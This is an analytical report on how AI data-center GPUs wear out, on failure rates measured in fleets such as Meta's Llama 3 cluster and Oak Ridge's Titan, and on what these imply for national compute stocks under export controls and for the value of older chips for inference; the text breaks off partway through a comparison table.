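A country cut off from new chips after rapid growth loses little computing power at first, because its stock is young and few chips are near the end of their lives. But it bought most of them within a couple of years of each other, so they wear out at nearly the same time. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the country has 85% of its computing power after three years, 61% after four and none after five. The drop to zero comes from giving every chip the same lifespan. With a realistic spread of lifespans, the decline starts earlier and tapers off slowly, but the country still loses more than half of the capacity it has left at year three by year five.

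The choice between a five-year and a nine-year chip life matters far more once purchases stop. While purchases were growing 2.5-fold a year, it changed the working stock by only 1%. Five years after the cut-off, the country has none of its initial stock left if chips last five years, and 97% if they last nine. If lifespans vary from chip to chip, the figures are 29% and 94%. An estimate of chip lifespan that is good enough for counting the world's compute may therefore be useless for predicting how quickly a cut-off will reduce a country's working stock.

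How fast the country's purchases were growing before the cut-off also matters. If they had been rising by only 1.3-fold a year, its stock would have been older at the cut-off, and with a fixed five-year life only 56% of it would be left after three years instead of 85%. Buying heavily just before losing access makes a country's stock both larger and younger.

Few buyers face a complete cut-off. Export controls on China have restricted its purchases without ending them, and it makes some chips of its own. The simplest version of this middle case is a buyer that can add a fixed amount of computing power each year and no more. Its stock grows until annual failures equal annual purchases, at which point it holds

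stock = annual purchases × average lifespan.

With an allowance of 1 million H100e a year, the stock levels off at 5 million if chips last five years on average and at 9 million if they last nine. After that, the whole allowance goes to replacing dead chips. Unlike the fast-growing buyer, this one would gain 80% more computing power from the longer life with the same annual purchases.

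## How a GPU wears out under sustained load

Whether a GPU lasts closer to five years or nine depends on which part fails first. A data-center GPU combines silicon, stacked memory, thousands of tiny joints and a circuit board with power and cooling equipment, and these age in different ways. Most knowledge about how silicon ages comes from device physics and laboratory tests, in which engineers run circuits at high temperature and voltage to make them fail sooner. The evidence on memory, boards and connectors also includes records from working GPUs.

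### Wear inside the silicon

Current flowing through a chip's copper wires pushes metal atoms along with it. This process, electromigration, leaves gaps that can break a circuit and piles up metal elsewhere, which can short one. The main stresses are temperature and current density, the current per unit of a wire's cross-section. Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, give Black's equation for the mean time to failure (MTTF):

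MTTF = (A ÷ Jⁿ) × exp(Eₐ ÷ kT)

A is a constant for the material and shape of the wire, J is the current density, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. The activation energy, Eₐ, is the energy an atom needs to move, and a higher value makes lifetime more sensitive to heat. For copper, Babu and colleagues put the exponent n at 1 to 2 and Eₐ at 0.8 to 1.2 eV. If n is 2, raising the current by 20% shortens expected life by 31%.

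Engineers use the temperature part of this equation, the Arrhenius factor, for many kinds of wear. It gives the ratio of aging speeds at a higher temperature T₂ and a lower one T₁:

acceleration = exp[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

*GreenDynaMix* (Lin, Griperay and colleagues, 2026) assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV for wear in silicon chips. With that value, the exponent in the Arrhenius factor is 0.69 for a chip running at 75 °C (348.15 K) instead of 65 °C (338.15 K). The hotter chip therefore ages almost exactly twice as fast, which shortens a ten-year life to five years. At the two ends of the range of activation energies for copper, it would age 2.2 or 3.3 times as fast. The calculation holds voltage and current fixed, and applies only to kinds of wear that follow the Arrhenius factor.

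Transistors also age through a process called bias temperature instability. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and a very thin insulating layer separates the gate from the current it controls. Under voltage and heat, electric charge gets trapped in and around this layer and raises the threshold, so the transistor switches more slowly. Part of this increase reverses when the voltage is off. According to Babu and colleagues, the increase in threshold grows with time to the power of 0.17. Under ten years of constant stress, half of the increase would therefore occur in the first two months, and going from five years to ten would add only about 12%.

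A GPU usually runs at the same speed even as its transistors slow with age, because the clock sets its pace. Designers leave some spare time in each clock cycle, called a guard band, to allow for this aging (*Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Once a signal arrives too late for its cycle, the chip makes mistakes. An operator would see years of normal service followed by wrong results or crashes, a pattern close to what economists call one-hoss shay depreciation.

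The insulating layer can also break down completely. A strong electric field creates defects in it, and over time these link up into a conducting path. Current leaking through the path heats the spot and creates more defects, until the insulation fails permanently. Voltage is the main stress, and heat speeds up the process. Operators probably can't distinguish this from other GPU failures, since error logs record symptoms and seldom the physical cause.

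### Joints, memory and boards

Silicon, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm. Each cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them, and small cracks can grow until a connection breaks. This damage depends more on the size and number of temperature swings than on the average temperature. A cracked joint can work when cold and fail when hot, so a server may stop detecting a GPU under load and find it again after a restart. This account is based on general experience with electronics, and it is hard to say what share of AI chip failures it explains.

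Stacked memory has many such joints. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the memory's reliability problems to the vertical connections through the stack, the tiny solder bumps between layers, and higher operating temperatures. The circuits around the memory cells also wear. In HBM3, the version on the H100, one driver circuit typically runs at a raised voltage and serves 32 bits at a time. A single worn driver can therefore corrupt all 32 bits, but the memory's built-in error correction can repair only 16.

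These faults appear as memory errors. The system corrects small errors, but larger ones usually stop the job, and operators may get little warning. Gu, Gu and colleagues studied more than 80,000 HBM units in systems that train large models and found that errors tend to arrive in bursts, which makes a unit's error history a poor guide to its next failure.

The clearest field example of wear comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. In 2016 the GPUs began to fail in unexpected numbers. The laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the failures to silver sulfide corrosion in a circuit-board resistor, a far simpler part than the GPU itself. Operators saw either memory errors or a GPU that had "fallen off the bus", meaning the host computer had lost contact with it. From these symptoms alone,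 they could easily have blamed the memory or the processor.

Connectors and control parts cause errors on newer GPUs. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analyzed error logs from a system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. Errors on the NVLink connections between GPUs can come from faulty hardware, bad connectors or poor installation. A GPU that loses contact with its power-management unit may be unable to change its clock speed. Many of these errors clear after a reset, so error counts greatly overstate the number of dead chips.

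A GPU generally works at full speed until it fails, but a cooling fault can slow it down first. If a fan or pump weakens, the GPU lowers its clock speed to avoid overheating. The owner loses output until someone repairs the cooling, though the chip itself may be undamaged.

### The bathtub curve and the Weibull distribution

Engineers often describe a product's failure rate over its life as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, stays low and roughly steady for years, then climbs as parts wear out. Babu and colleagues place the climb at 7 to 10 years for integrated circuits in general. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer peaked much earlier, at around 3.5 years. A weak part on the board can make a GPU fail well before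 its silicon wears out.

The Weibull distribution can represent any one of the three phases. Its survival function is

S(t) = exp[−(t ÷ η)ᵐ],

where η is the age by which 63% of chips have failed and m sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if m is below 1, stays constant if m equals 1, and rises if m is above 1. To reproduce the whole bathtub, an analyst multiplies the survival functions of separate causes, one for each phase, on the assumption that the causes act independently. Real data can be messier. Min and colleagues needed a mixture of two distributions for Titan's memory errors, because the failures had two separate peaks.

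The shape matters as much as the average. The three groups of chips below all have a mean life of seven years.

| Age (years) | Constant failure rate (m = 1) | Rising failure rate (m = 5) | Every chip lasts exactly 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 5 | 49% | 89% | 100% |
| 9 | 28% | 10% | 0% |

A company that bought 10,000 A100s, or 3,150 H100e, would have about 1,540 H100e left after five years with a constant failure rate, 2,790 with gradual wear-out, and all 3,150 with a sharp wear-out age. By the ninth year, the order would be reversed. With a constant failure rate, an old chip is no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one, so some chips survive for a very long time.

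This is also why the mean time between failures (MTBF) is a poor guide to lifespan. If 2% of a young fleet fails each year, its MTBF is about 50 years, but nobody expects a GPU to run that long. If the same fleet also wears out along the m = 5 curve, about 80% of the chips would survive five years and only 8% would survive nine. Wear-out would add less than one percentage point to losses over the first three years, so it would barely be visible in records from a young fleet.

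### Training, inference, cooling and power

A long training run keeps chips hot for weeks, which promotes electromigration and transistor aging. Inference load often follows daily demand, so the chips spend more time cool but go through more temperature swings, which strain the joints. Lin and colleagues estimate silicon aging by averaging the Arrhenius factor over time instead of averaging the temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that spends half its time at 75 °C and half at 45 °C ages about 1.6 times as fast as one that stays at 60 °C, but little more than half as fast as one that stays at 75 °C.

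Chips still age under light use. Simulations in *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) suggest that lightly loaded parts of a chip run cooler but can suffer more from bias temperature instability, because their transistors stay at the same voltage for long periods. Busy inference can also be as steady a load as training. When Lin and colleagues ran language models continuously on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card, it settled at 70 to 75 °C, compared with about 50 °C for a 3D game.

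There are physical reasons to expect steady training to wear out silicon faster and bursty inference to wear out joints faster, but they don't establish which causes more GPU failures. Public accounts of service life conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that the chips last one to three years, or longer at lower utilization. But Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure technology, has said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs still run at 100% utilization, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. The architect's estimate comes without data. Vahdat's statement concerns a different chip and only the units that survived, but it does show that some accelerators can withstand heavy use for eight years.

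On Oak Ridge's air-cooled Titan supercomputer, GPUs farther from the cool air failed more often. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same records, finds that GPUs in the top section of each cabinet did not survive as well as those at the bottom. Oak Ridge also found more failures among heavily used GPUs, so temperature was not the only influence. Liquid cooling can keep a chip cooler than air cooling at the same power. By the Arrhenius factor, 10 °C of extra cooling would roughly double the life of the silicon. It would not prevent leaks or pump failures, and operators lose some of the benefit if they use the extra cooling to run the chip harder. There is little public data comparing failures under air and liquid cooling on current AI chips.

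As of 2026, GPUs that draw more than 1,000 watts have not been in service long enough to show when they wear out, whereas the first A100s are six years old. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, give 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200 system, against 700 for an H100. The silicon does not necessarily run hotter, because a Blackwell GPU spreads its power over two large dies and an H100 has one, but the board and its connectors must carry more current. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper backplane linking the GPUs in a GB200 rack remained unreliable even after long pre-delivery testing, which is an early failure, at the left end of the bathtub curve.

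### What makes a GPU last longer

The simplest way to slow aging is to lower the clock speed. A slower clock needs less voltage, so the chip draws less current and produces less heat, which slows all three kinds of wear in the silicon. Lin and colleagues built a controller that lowers the clock to hold a target temperature, then recovers speed by doing some of the model's arithmetic in a shorter number format. On an L40S, a data-center GPU, average temperature fell from 45.8 to 41.6 °C and the calculated aging rate fell by 29%. Output dropped from 251 to 245 tokens per second, and the model's predictions became slightly worse.

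Where wear follows the Arrhenius factor, a 29% slower aging rate means about 41% more life. Lin and colleagues calculated this gain from temperature, not from observed failures. They left out the direct benefit of lower voltage and current, so the true effect on the silicon could be larger, though it would not help much with a bad connector.

Memory can also run below its standard voltage. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) measured a 19% safety margin on an older generation of HBM. Lowering the voltage within that margin cut the memory's power consumption by a factor of 1.5, but lowering it further caused bit errors. Margins also allow for aging, so an owner cannot safely use the whole margin on a chip that must last for years.

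A GPU can repair some memory faults itself. Since the A100 generation, Nvidia has included spare rows in every bank, or block, of GPU memory. When a row goes bad, the GPU can redirect its address to a spare at the next reset. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* describes the change as permanent and gives a limit of 512 remappings per GPU. The earlier method took up to 64 faulty sections of memory out of use, which left gaps. Remapping leaves no such gaps, so a repaired A100 can keep its full memory.

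A GPU's spare memory rows eventually run out. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU can qualify for return and replacement if a memory bank needs a ninth remapping for uncorrectable errors, if a row that the GPU has already replaced fails again, or if the GPU passes 512 remappings in total. Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel, if one is available, at the third uncorrectable error in one bank. In the logs that Cui and colleagues studied, row remapping and related features limited the effect on running programs in about 71% of double-bit memory errors, which basic error correction can detect but not fix.

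When internal repair fails, the operator can often replace one GPU module and keep the rest of the server. Replacing only the memory is much harder because HBM is in the same package as the processor. Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory* quotes AMD engineers making this point about their own accelerator, in contrast to ordinary memory sticks, which a technician can swap. Board parts are easier to fix. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in the paper behind Oak Ridge's account, describe three rounds of rework on Titan's GPUs, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Such repairs are most valuable to owners who cannot buy replacements, for example because of sanctions, since they can keep using a working processor after a resistor fails.

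## Failure rates measured in real GPU fleets

GPU operators' logs mix interrupted jobs, repairable faults and dead chips. A job is interrupted when a program stops, whether because of a chip, a cable or a software bug. A repairable fault is fixed by a reset, a new part or a spare row of memory, and the chip returns to service, so the log shows a failure although the owner has lost no computing power. Only dead chips, which never return to service, reduce a compute stock. Most published figures, however, count interrupted jobs, which are hard to miss when thousands of GPUs stop at once.

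To compare fleets of different sizes, an analyst can divide the events by the GPU-years of operation:

annualized rate = events ÷ (number of GPUs × days observed ÷ 365).

The arithmetic works for any kind of event, so the result is a death rate only if every event is a death.

### Meta's Llama 3 run

The most cited figures come from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and similar work, and the other 419 were unexpected. Those 54 days amounted to about 2,420 GPU-years (16,384 × 54 ÷ 365).

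Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, including errors on the NVLink connections between them, which gives an annualized failure rate of about 6%. Adding 72 failures of the GPUs' stacked memory raises it to 9%. Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate of the world's stock used a broader count of 268 GPU-related failures, which gives 11% a year, or an MTBF of about 9 years. Counting all 419 interruptions gives 17% a year, or an MTBF of 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses this last rate, rounded to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, as the failure rate of a single H100. But Meta found a confirmed or suspected hardware cause for only 78% of the interruptions, and some of that hardware was not a GPU.

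Two percentages in the Llama 3 paper don't match its counts. The paper attributes 58.7% of 419 unexpected interruptions to GPU issues, which would be 246, but its counts add up to 268. It also attributes 30.1% to faulty GPUs, a figure that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, repeats, but the count of 148 is 35% of 419. Both gaps are 22 interruptions, so the counts are probably right and the percentages wrong.

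These rates count interruptions, so they overstate how often GPUs fail permanently. A GPU that stops a job may work again after a reset, and one bad GPU can stop a job several times before anyone removes it. The rates also miss GPUs that fail a test between jobs or during planned maintenance, but this error is smaller. The run covered less than two months in the life of fairly new chips, so it doesn't show how often H100s fail in their fifth year.

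### Other large training clusters

Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 during the Llama 3 run. With eight GPUs in each server, this is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. Of the 678 interruptions listed, 214 came from the GPUs' memory, arithmetic units or temperature, or about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. Another 122 came from devices on the PCIe connection, some of them GPUs and others storage drives. Including all of these would raise the rate to about 5.

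Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's job, while faulty arithmetic has fallen from first to fourth. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the change to fixes for particular faults and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation removes suspect chips from the job before they can stop it again, so interruptions can fall even as more chips sit idle or go back to the vendor.

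The improvement may not carry over to larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. That works out to about 29 failures per 100 GPUs a year, nearly three times the rate of the smaller job.

Failure rates can also differ widely between clusters that use the same chip. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two A100 clusters at Meta, one with about 16,000 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. It counts a failure when a job on more than 128 GPUs stopped because a server went down, or stopped within minutes of a serious hardware alarm. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34, or 30 and 11 per 100 GPUs a year. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster, perhaps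 because its workloads were heavier. Replacements and interruptions therefore seem to rise together, but the ratio of replacement rates does not show how many GPUs Meta replaced.

The larger cluster's failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause in late 2023, a new test of storage connections took servers offline in spring 2024, and bad network links on a few servers caused a spike that summer. Worn-out GPUs caused none of these problems. Kokolis and colleagues also found that adding a health check tends to raise the measured failure rate because it exposes faults that operators had been missing, so a carefully monitored fleet can have a higher measured rate than a neglected one.

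A few bad servers cause a disproportionate share of job failures. Meta searched for "lemon" servers, which repeatedly caused jobs to fail but passed the usual checks, and found 40 across the two clusters, less than 2% of the servers in each. GPUs were the root cause in 28% of cases, and memory modules, cables, processors and other parts caused the rest. Detecting these servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

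One widely repeated figure from this study doesn't match its measured failure rate. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on surviving interruptions, cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean more than 100 failures per 100 GPUs a year. The measured rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days implies 29 hours, and it matches Kokolis and colleagues' projection of 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs.

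Earlier runs had higher failure rates. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, Meta had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks while training its OPT model on 992 A100s, or over 100 per 100 GPUs a year. The team behind BLOOM, an open language model, lost one or two GPUs a week out of 384, or 14% to 27% a year. But a GPU failure in such reports may only mean that a GPU needed attention, since permanent losses at that rate would have required a steady supply of replacements. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems "almost every week" on 480 GPUs, or about 10 per 100 GPUs a year, and its team managed with four spare servers.

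The largest count comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteRobust, the company's system for managing failures, detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, and mentions them alongside a training job on 9,600 GPUs. The failures almost certainly come from many more GPUs, so dividing them by 9,600 would overstate the failure rate. If they all came from that job, it would have failed every three minutes, yet it spent 97% of its time on useful training.

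### Errors on Delta and the reliability of newer chips

An error log can be an even poorer measure of how many chips have died. Cui and colleagues studied about 2.3 years of logs from the 848 Ampere GPUs (A40s and A100s) in Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They recorded 63,253 errors, an average of about 32 per GPU per year. Most were uncontained memory errors, meaning the GPU failed to confine the damage to one program. Only four GPUs had these errors, and one produced 99% of them. In one case the errors continued for 17 days before anyone cleared them.

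Counting GPUs instead of errors gives a much lower failure rate. Six of the 848 GPUs had a double-bit memory error, mostly during the system's testing phase, and the operators probably replaced them. That is about 0.3% of the fleet a year. Servers also lost contact with a GPU 31 times, often because of a loose connection. Even if each of those errors had been a separate dead GPU, the total would be only 1.9% a year. Other faults could add to this, but most of the remaining errors were kinds that a reset or reboot normally clears.

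The same group's *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) compares Delta's A100s with its newer H100s, 1,056 GPUs in all. Each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, and the H100's repair features were inadequate for its larger memory. Its other critical hardware was considerably more reliable than the A100's. This fits Meta's experience, in which memory became the main cause of interruptions as other faults declined.

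Evidence from Alibaba is more favorable to the H100. *TrainMover*, citing Alibaba's fault-diagnosis system Aegis, reports that the H100's mean time to failure was twice the A100's. The two results are compatible if memory accounts for only a small share of failures on Alibaba's servers, or if Alibaba's operators count only failures that stop a job. Support for the claim that each generation of AI chips is less reliable than the last is mixed at best.

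### Titan and its defective resistor

The only long public record of GPU failures comes from Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer whose GPUs suffered from resistor corrosion. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per server. The main Oak Ridge study covers more than 100,000 GPU-years over six years of production.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan's operators had expected a GPU failure every day. For the first two and a half years, they got one a week, or about 0.3% of the GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015 and peaked at an average of 12 servers a day, an annualized rate of 23%.

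By late 2016, investigators had traced the corrosion to the maker's use of a resistor without protection against sulfur. The damage was permanent, and the operators couldn't easily repair it on site, so they replaced whole modules. By July 2017 they had replaced about 9,500, many before they failed. To choose which to replace early, they used a model from Nvidia that predicted failures from a card's age, location and exposure to heat. Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so Oak Ridge could not replace every module.

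These numbers cast doubt on the MTBF of 2.9 years that analysts attribute to Titan, which matches the low end of Epoch AI's lifespan range. Even at the peak rate of 12 losses a day among 18,688 GPUs, the MTBF would be 4.3 years. If it had been 2.9 years throughout, nearly 90% of the cards would have failed within six years. In the cleaned data in *SSH-Net*, only 4,220 of 19,319 cards (22%) failed at least once, or roughly 4% a year. The 2.9-year figure is not a plausible average life for a K20X, let alone an H100, and might describe only the cards that failed or include repeated errors on the same card.

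Titan also shows that unreliable GPUs can still be useful. In mid-2017 it had 9,500 newer cards and 9,188 older ones. The newer group had about one failure a day, and the older group about five. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 older cards would average 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on the same number of newer ones. Oak Ridge kept both groups in service and steered its largest jobs toward the newer cards, leaving more of the older ones for small jobs, where a failure loses less work.

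The table puts all these fleets on a common scale where the counts allow it.

| Fleet | Period | What counts as a failure | Result | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3: 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruption | 419 (268 GPU-related) | 17 (11 GPU-related) |
| Meta, later job: about 32,000 GPUs | About 74 days, from the stated rate | Unexpected interruption | 678 (214 to 336 GPU-related) | 10 (3 to 5 GPU-related) |
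| Meta, larger research cluster: 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Large job stopped by a server or hardware fault | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 30 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster: 8,000 A100s | 11 months | Large job stopped by a server or hardware fault | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 11 |
| Meta, OPT: 992 A100s | 2 weeks | Interruption | Over 40 | Over 100 |
| BLOOM: 384 GPUs | Training run | GPU failure | 1 to 2 a week | 14 to 27 |
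| K2: 480 GPUs | Training run | Hardware problem | Almost one a week | About 10 |
| ByteDance: probably far more than 9,600 GPUs | 3 months | Explicit or implicit failure | 44,184 | Unknown |
| Alibaba: A100s and H100s | – | Failure in the Aegis data | H100 lasts twice as long between failures | Unknown |
| Delta: 848 A40s and A100s | About 2.3 years | GPU with a double-bit memory error | 6 GPUs | 0.3 |
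| Delta: 1,056 A100s and H100s | 2.5 years | Logged memory error | 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 | Unknown |
| Titan: 18,688 K20Xs | 2013 to mid-2015 | GPU failure | 1 a week | 0.3 |
| Titan: 18,688 K20Xs | Peak of the defect | Server lost to a GPU failure | 12 a day | 23 |
| Titan: 19,319 cards in the cleaned data | About 6 years | First failure of a card | 4,220 cards | About 4 |

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

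The one-to-three-year estimate in Tom's Hardware can't be traced beyond an unnamed Google architect. It has no stated fleet, observation period or definition of failure, so the only way to test it is to work out what it would imply for other fleets and compare that with their actual failure rates.

If GPUs died at a constant rate and lasted three years on average, about 800 of Meta's 16,384 H100s would have died during the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. With an average life of one year, about 2,400 would have died. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, including software, and 268 of them came from GPUs.

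The H100s in the Llama 3 data were new, so the data can't rule out that the failures the claim predicts come later, when the chips wear out. Evidence from older fleets makes this unlikely. In a blog post responding to the claim, Sean Goedecke points to Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that the laboratory had bought another 27,000 to replace them. He also cites an anonymous comment about an academic cluster that had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. Neither is strong evidence, since the comment is hearsay and a laboratory could replace thousands of GPUs without announcing it. But if GPUs lasted three years at most, Summit would have had to replace its entire fleet at least once, which would have been hard to miss.

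Titan is the strongest evidence for the claim, because its GPU failures peaked when the cards were about three and a half years old. But one cheap part caused that peak, and most cards in the cleaned data had no recorded failures.

The architect may have used "service life" to mean the time before an owner moves a chip to less demanding work or replaces it with a faster one, rather than the time before it fails. One to three years would still be short by that definition, since leading chips have stayed in frontier training for a median of 3.9 years, but it would not be absurd for a company that always wants the newest hardware. As an estimate of when GPUs break, one to three years conflicts with nearly all the available data.

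### Wrong answers and lost time

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong results, a problem known as silent data corruption. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighboring weights in a 2-trillion-weight model jumped to enormous values. Salpekar and colleagues find such servers by running the same short training task on many machines, with all randomness removed, and looking for any machine whose result differs.

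Seven servers out of about 4,000 is less than 0.2%, so silent corruption barely affects the size of a compute stock. It matters more for trust in the results. Meta took between several hours and several days to find the source of the corruption, and an owner with less skilled staff might never notice that an aging chip was making mistakes. Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about silent corruption, though users can complain only about errors they detect.

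Restarts cost far more computing than dead chips do. In ordinary training, every GPU must wait when one fails, and the job then resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. Saving more often wastes time, while saving less often means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI expresses the trade-off as

share of time lost = c ÷ t + g × λ × t ÷ 2,

where c is the time it takes to save, t the time between saves, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate per GPU. For Llama 3, the best interval was about four minutes and the loss about 2.1%. The formula leaves out the restart itself. At Epoch AI's estimate of roughly five minutes for recovery and one failure every three hours, restarts would take up nearly another 3%. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, which is consistent with both losses plus some maintenance.

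Larger jobs lose more training time because failures come more often and restarts take longer. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. With about 100,000 GPUs, a failure came every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10, which would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. A cluster's owner could therefore lose over half of its training output even with all but a few of its chips working. Salpekar and colleagues raised the useful share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the others can continue while one recovers. Losses from failures and restarts reduce the computation performed over time but not the compute stock, and better software can recover them.

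### A range for permanent losses

Failure probably takes between 1% and 5% of chips out of service permanently each year during their first five years. This range is a judgment, because no large operator in these studies reports the number of permanent GPU failures by age.

The upper end of the range, 5%, comes from Meta's recent job. A higher rate would require nearly every interruption that might have involved a GPU to end with that GPU being scrapped, or many GPUs to have failed permanently without interrupting a job. The Llama 3 run had about 11 GPU-related interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, so a 5% loss there would mean that almost half of them ended with a scrapped GPU. Titan's average of about 4% falls within the range even though it includes failures from defective resistors. Delta's memory failures and Titan's early years both suggest a lower end of about 0.3%, but Delta's figure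 covers only one kind of fault, and Titan's early record ended just before the defect appeared. Large AI clusters also run hotter and more complicated hardware than Titan did.

If an owner started with 10,000 A100s and replaced none of them, about 7,700 to 9,500 would still work after five years at these rates. Epoch AI's bell curve with a mean life of five years would leave only 5,000. That curve is too pessimistic for physical failure alone, though it may be closer to the truth if it also covers chips that owners retire. A manufacturing defect could still put a particular fleet well outside the range. One year at Titan's peak rate would destroy more chips than five years at 4%.

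Operators could narrow the range with records they already keep, especially the number of GPUs they buy each year, the number they return to the manufacturer, and what happens to the returned ones. A module that Nvidia repairs and ships to another customer leaves one company's stock but remains part of the world's. The records would also need to distinguish failed chips from working ones that the owner removed to make room for newer models.

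In 2025, Patel and Nishball described unreliable connections inside Blackwell GB200 racks, but no one has yet published a count of dead GPUs comparable to Titan's. Kokolis and colleagues expected these systems to make the rack, instead of the server, the unit of repair. One bad connector could then take dozens of healthy GPUs offline, so a count of idle GPUs would overstate the number of dead ones by even more than it does today.

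The largest gap in the data is for chips older than five years. Wear-out barely shows in a young fleet's records, so the 1% to 5% range cannot simply be extended to years six through eight. Titan's GPUs reached that age, but many were replacements, and the K20X had 6 gigabytes of conventional memory instead of the stacked memory that now causes the most interruptions at Meta. Even the oldest A100s are only just past five years old. Summit's maintenance records may be the best place to look, since its V100s had stacked memory and ran for about six years.

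## Counting older chips for training and for inference

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 A100s still work after five years. They count as about 2,800 H100e, but that figure reflects only arithmetic speed. They could be worth about 5,400 H100s for generating text and fewer than 1,500 for training in the FP8 format.

### The roofline model

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode it writes the reply one token at a time. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* explains the difference between them with a ratio:

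arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory.

A chip cannot calculate faster than its peak speed, or faster than its memory supplies numbers. Its attainable speed is therefore the lower of two limits:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

On a graph, the limit climbs with intensity and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof, which gives the roofline model its name. The bend, or ridge point, is where the two limits cross:

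ridge point = peak arithmetic speed ÷ memory bandwidth.

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the H100, which puts its ridge point at 591 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of workloads that perform fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic throughput limits the rest.

Each weight takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. With one-byte weights, a 1,000-token prompt yields about 2,000 operations for every byte of weights that the chip reads, so arithmetic limits prefill. Decode for a single user yields only two. Serving several users at once multiplies the work per byte, and the crossover comes at

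number of users = peak arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth).

For an H100 this is about 295 users.

Batching helps less in long conversations. The model keeps a record of the text so far, the KV cache, and reads all of it for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so adding users adds reading as well as arithmetic. Models save some reading by letting several attention heads (units that look back over the text) share each cached entry. If eight heads share an 8-bit entry, the intensity is about 16 operations per byte, regardless of the number of users. NVIDIA adds that processing a short new message after a long cached text behaves like decode, although it is technically prefill.

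### The H20 and the A100 under two weights

The H20 has slow arithmetic and fast memory, so its ridge point is very low and it reaches its arithmetic limit with far fewer users than an H100 does.

| | H100 | H20 | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 624 |
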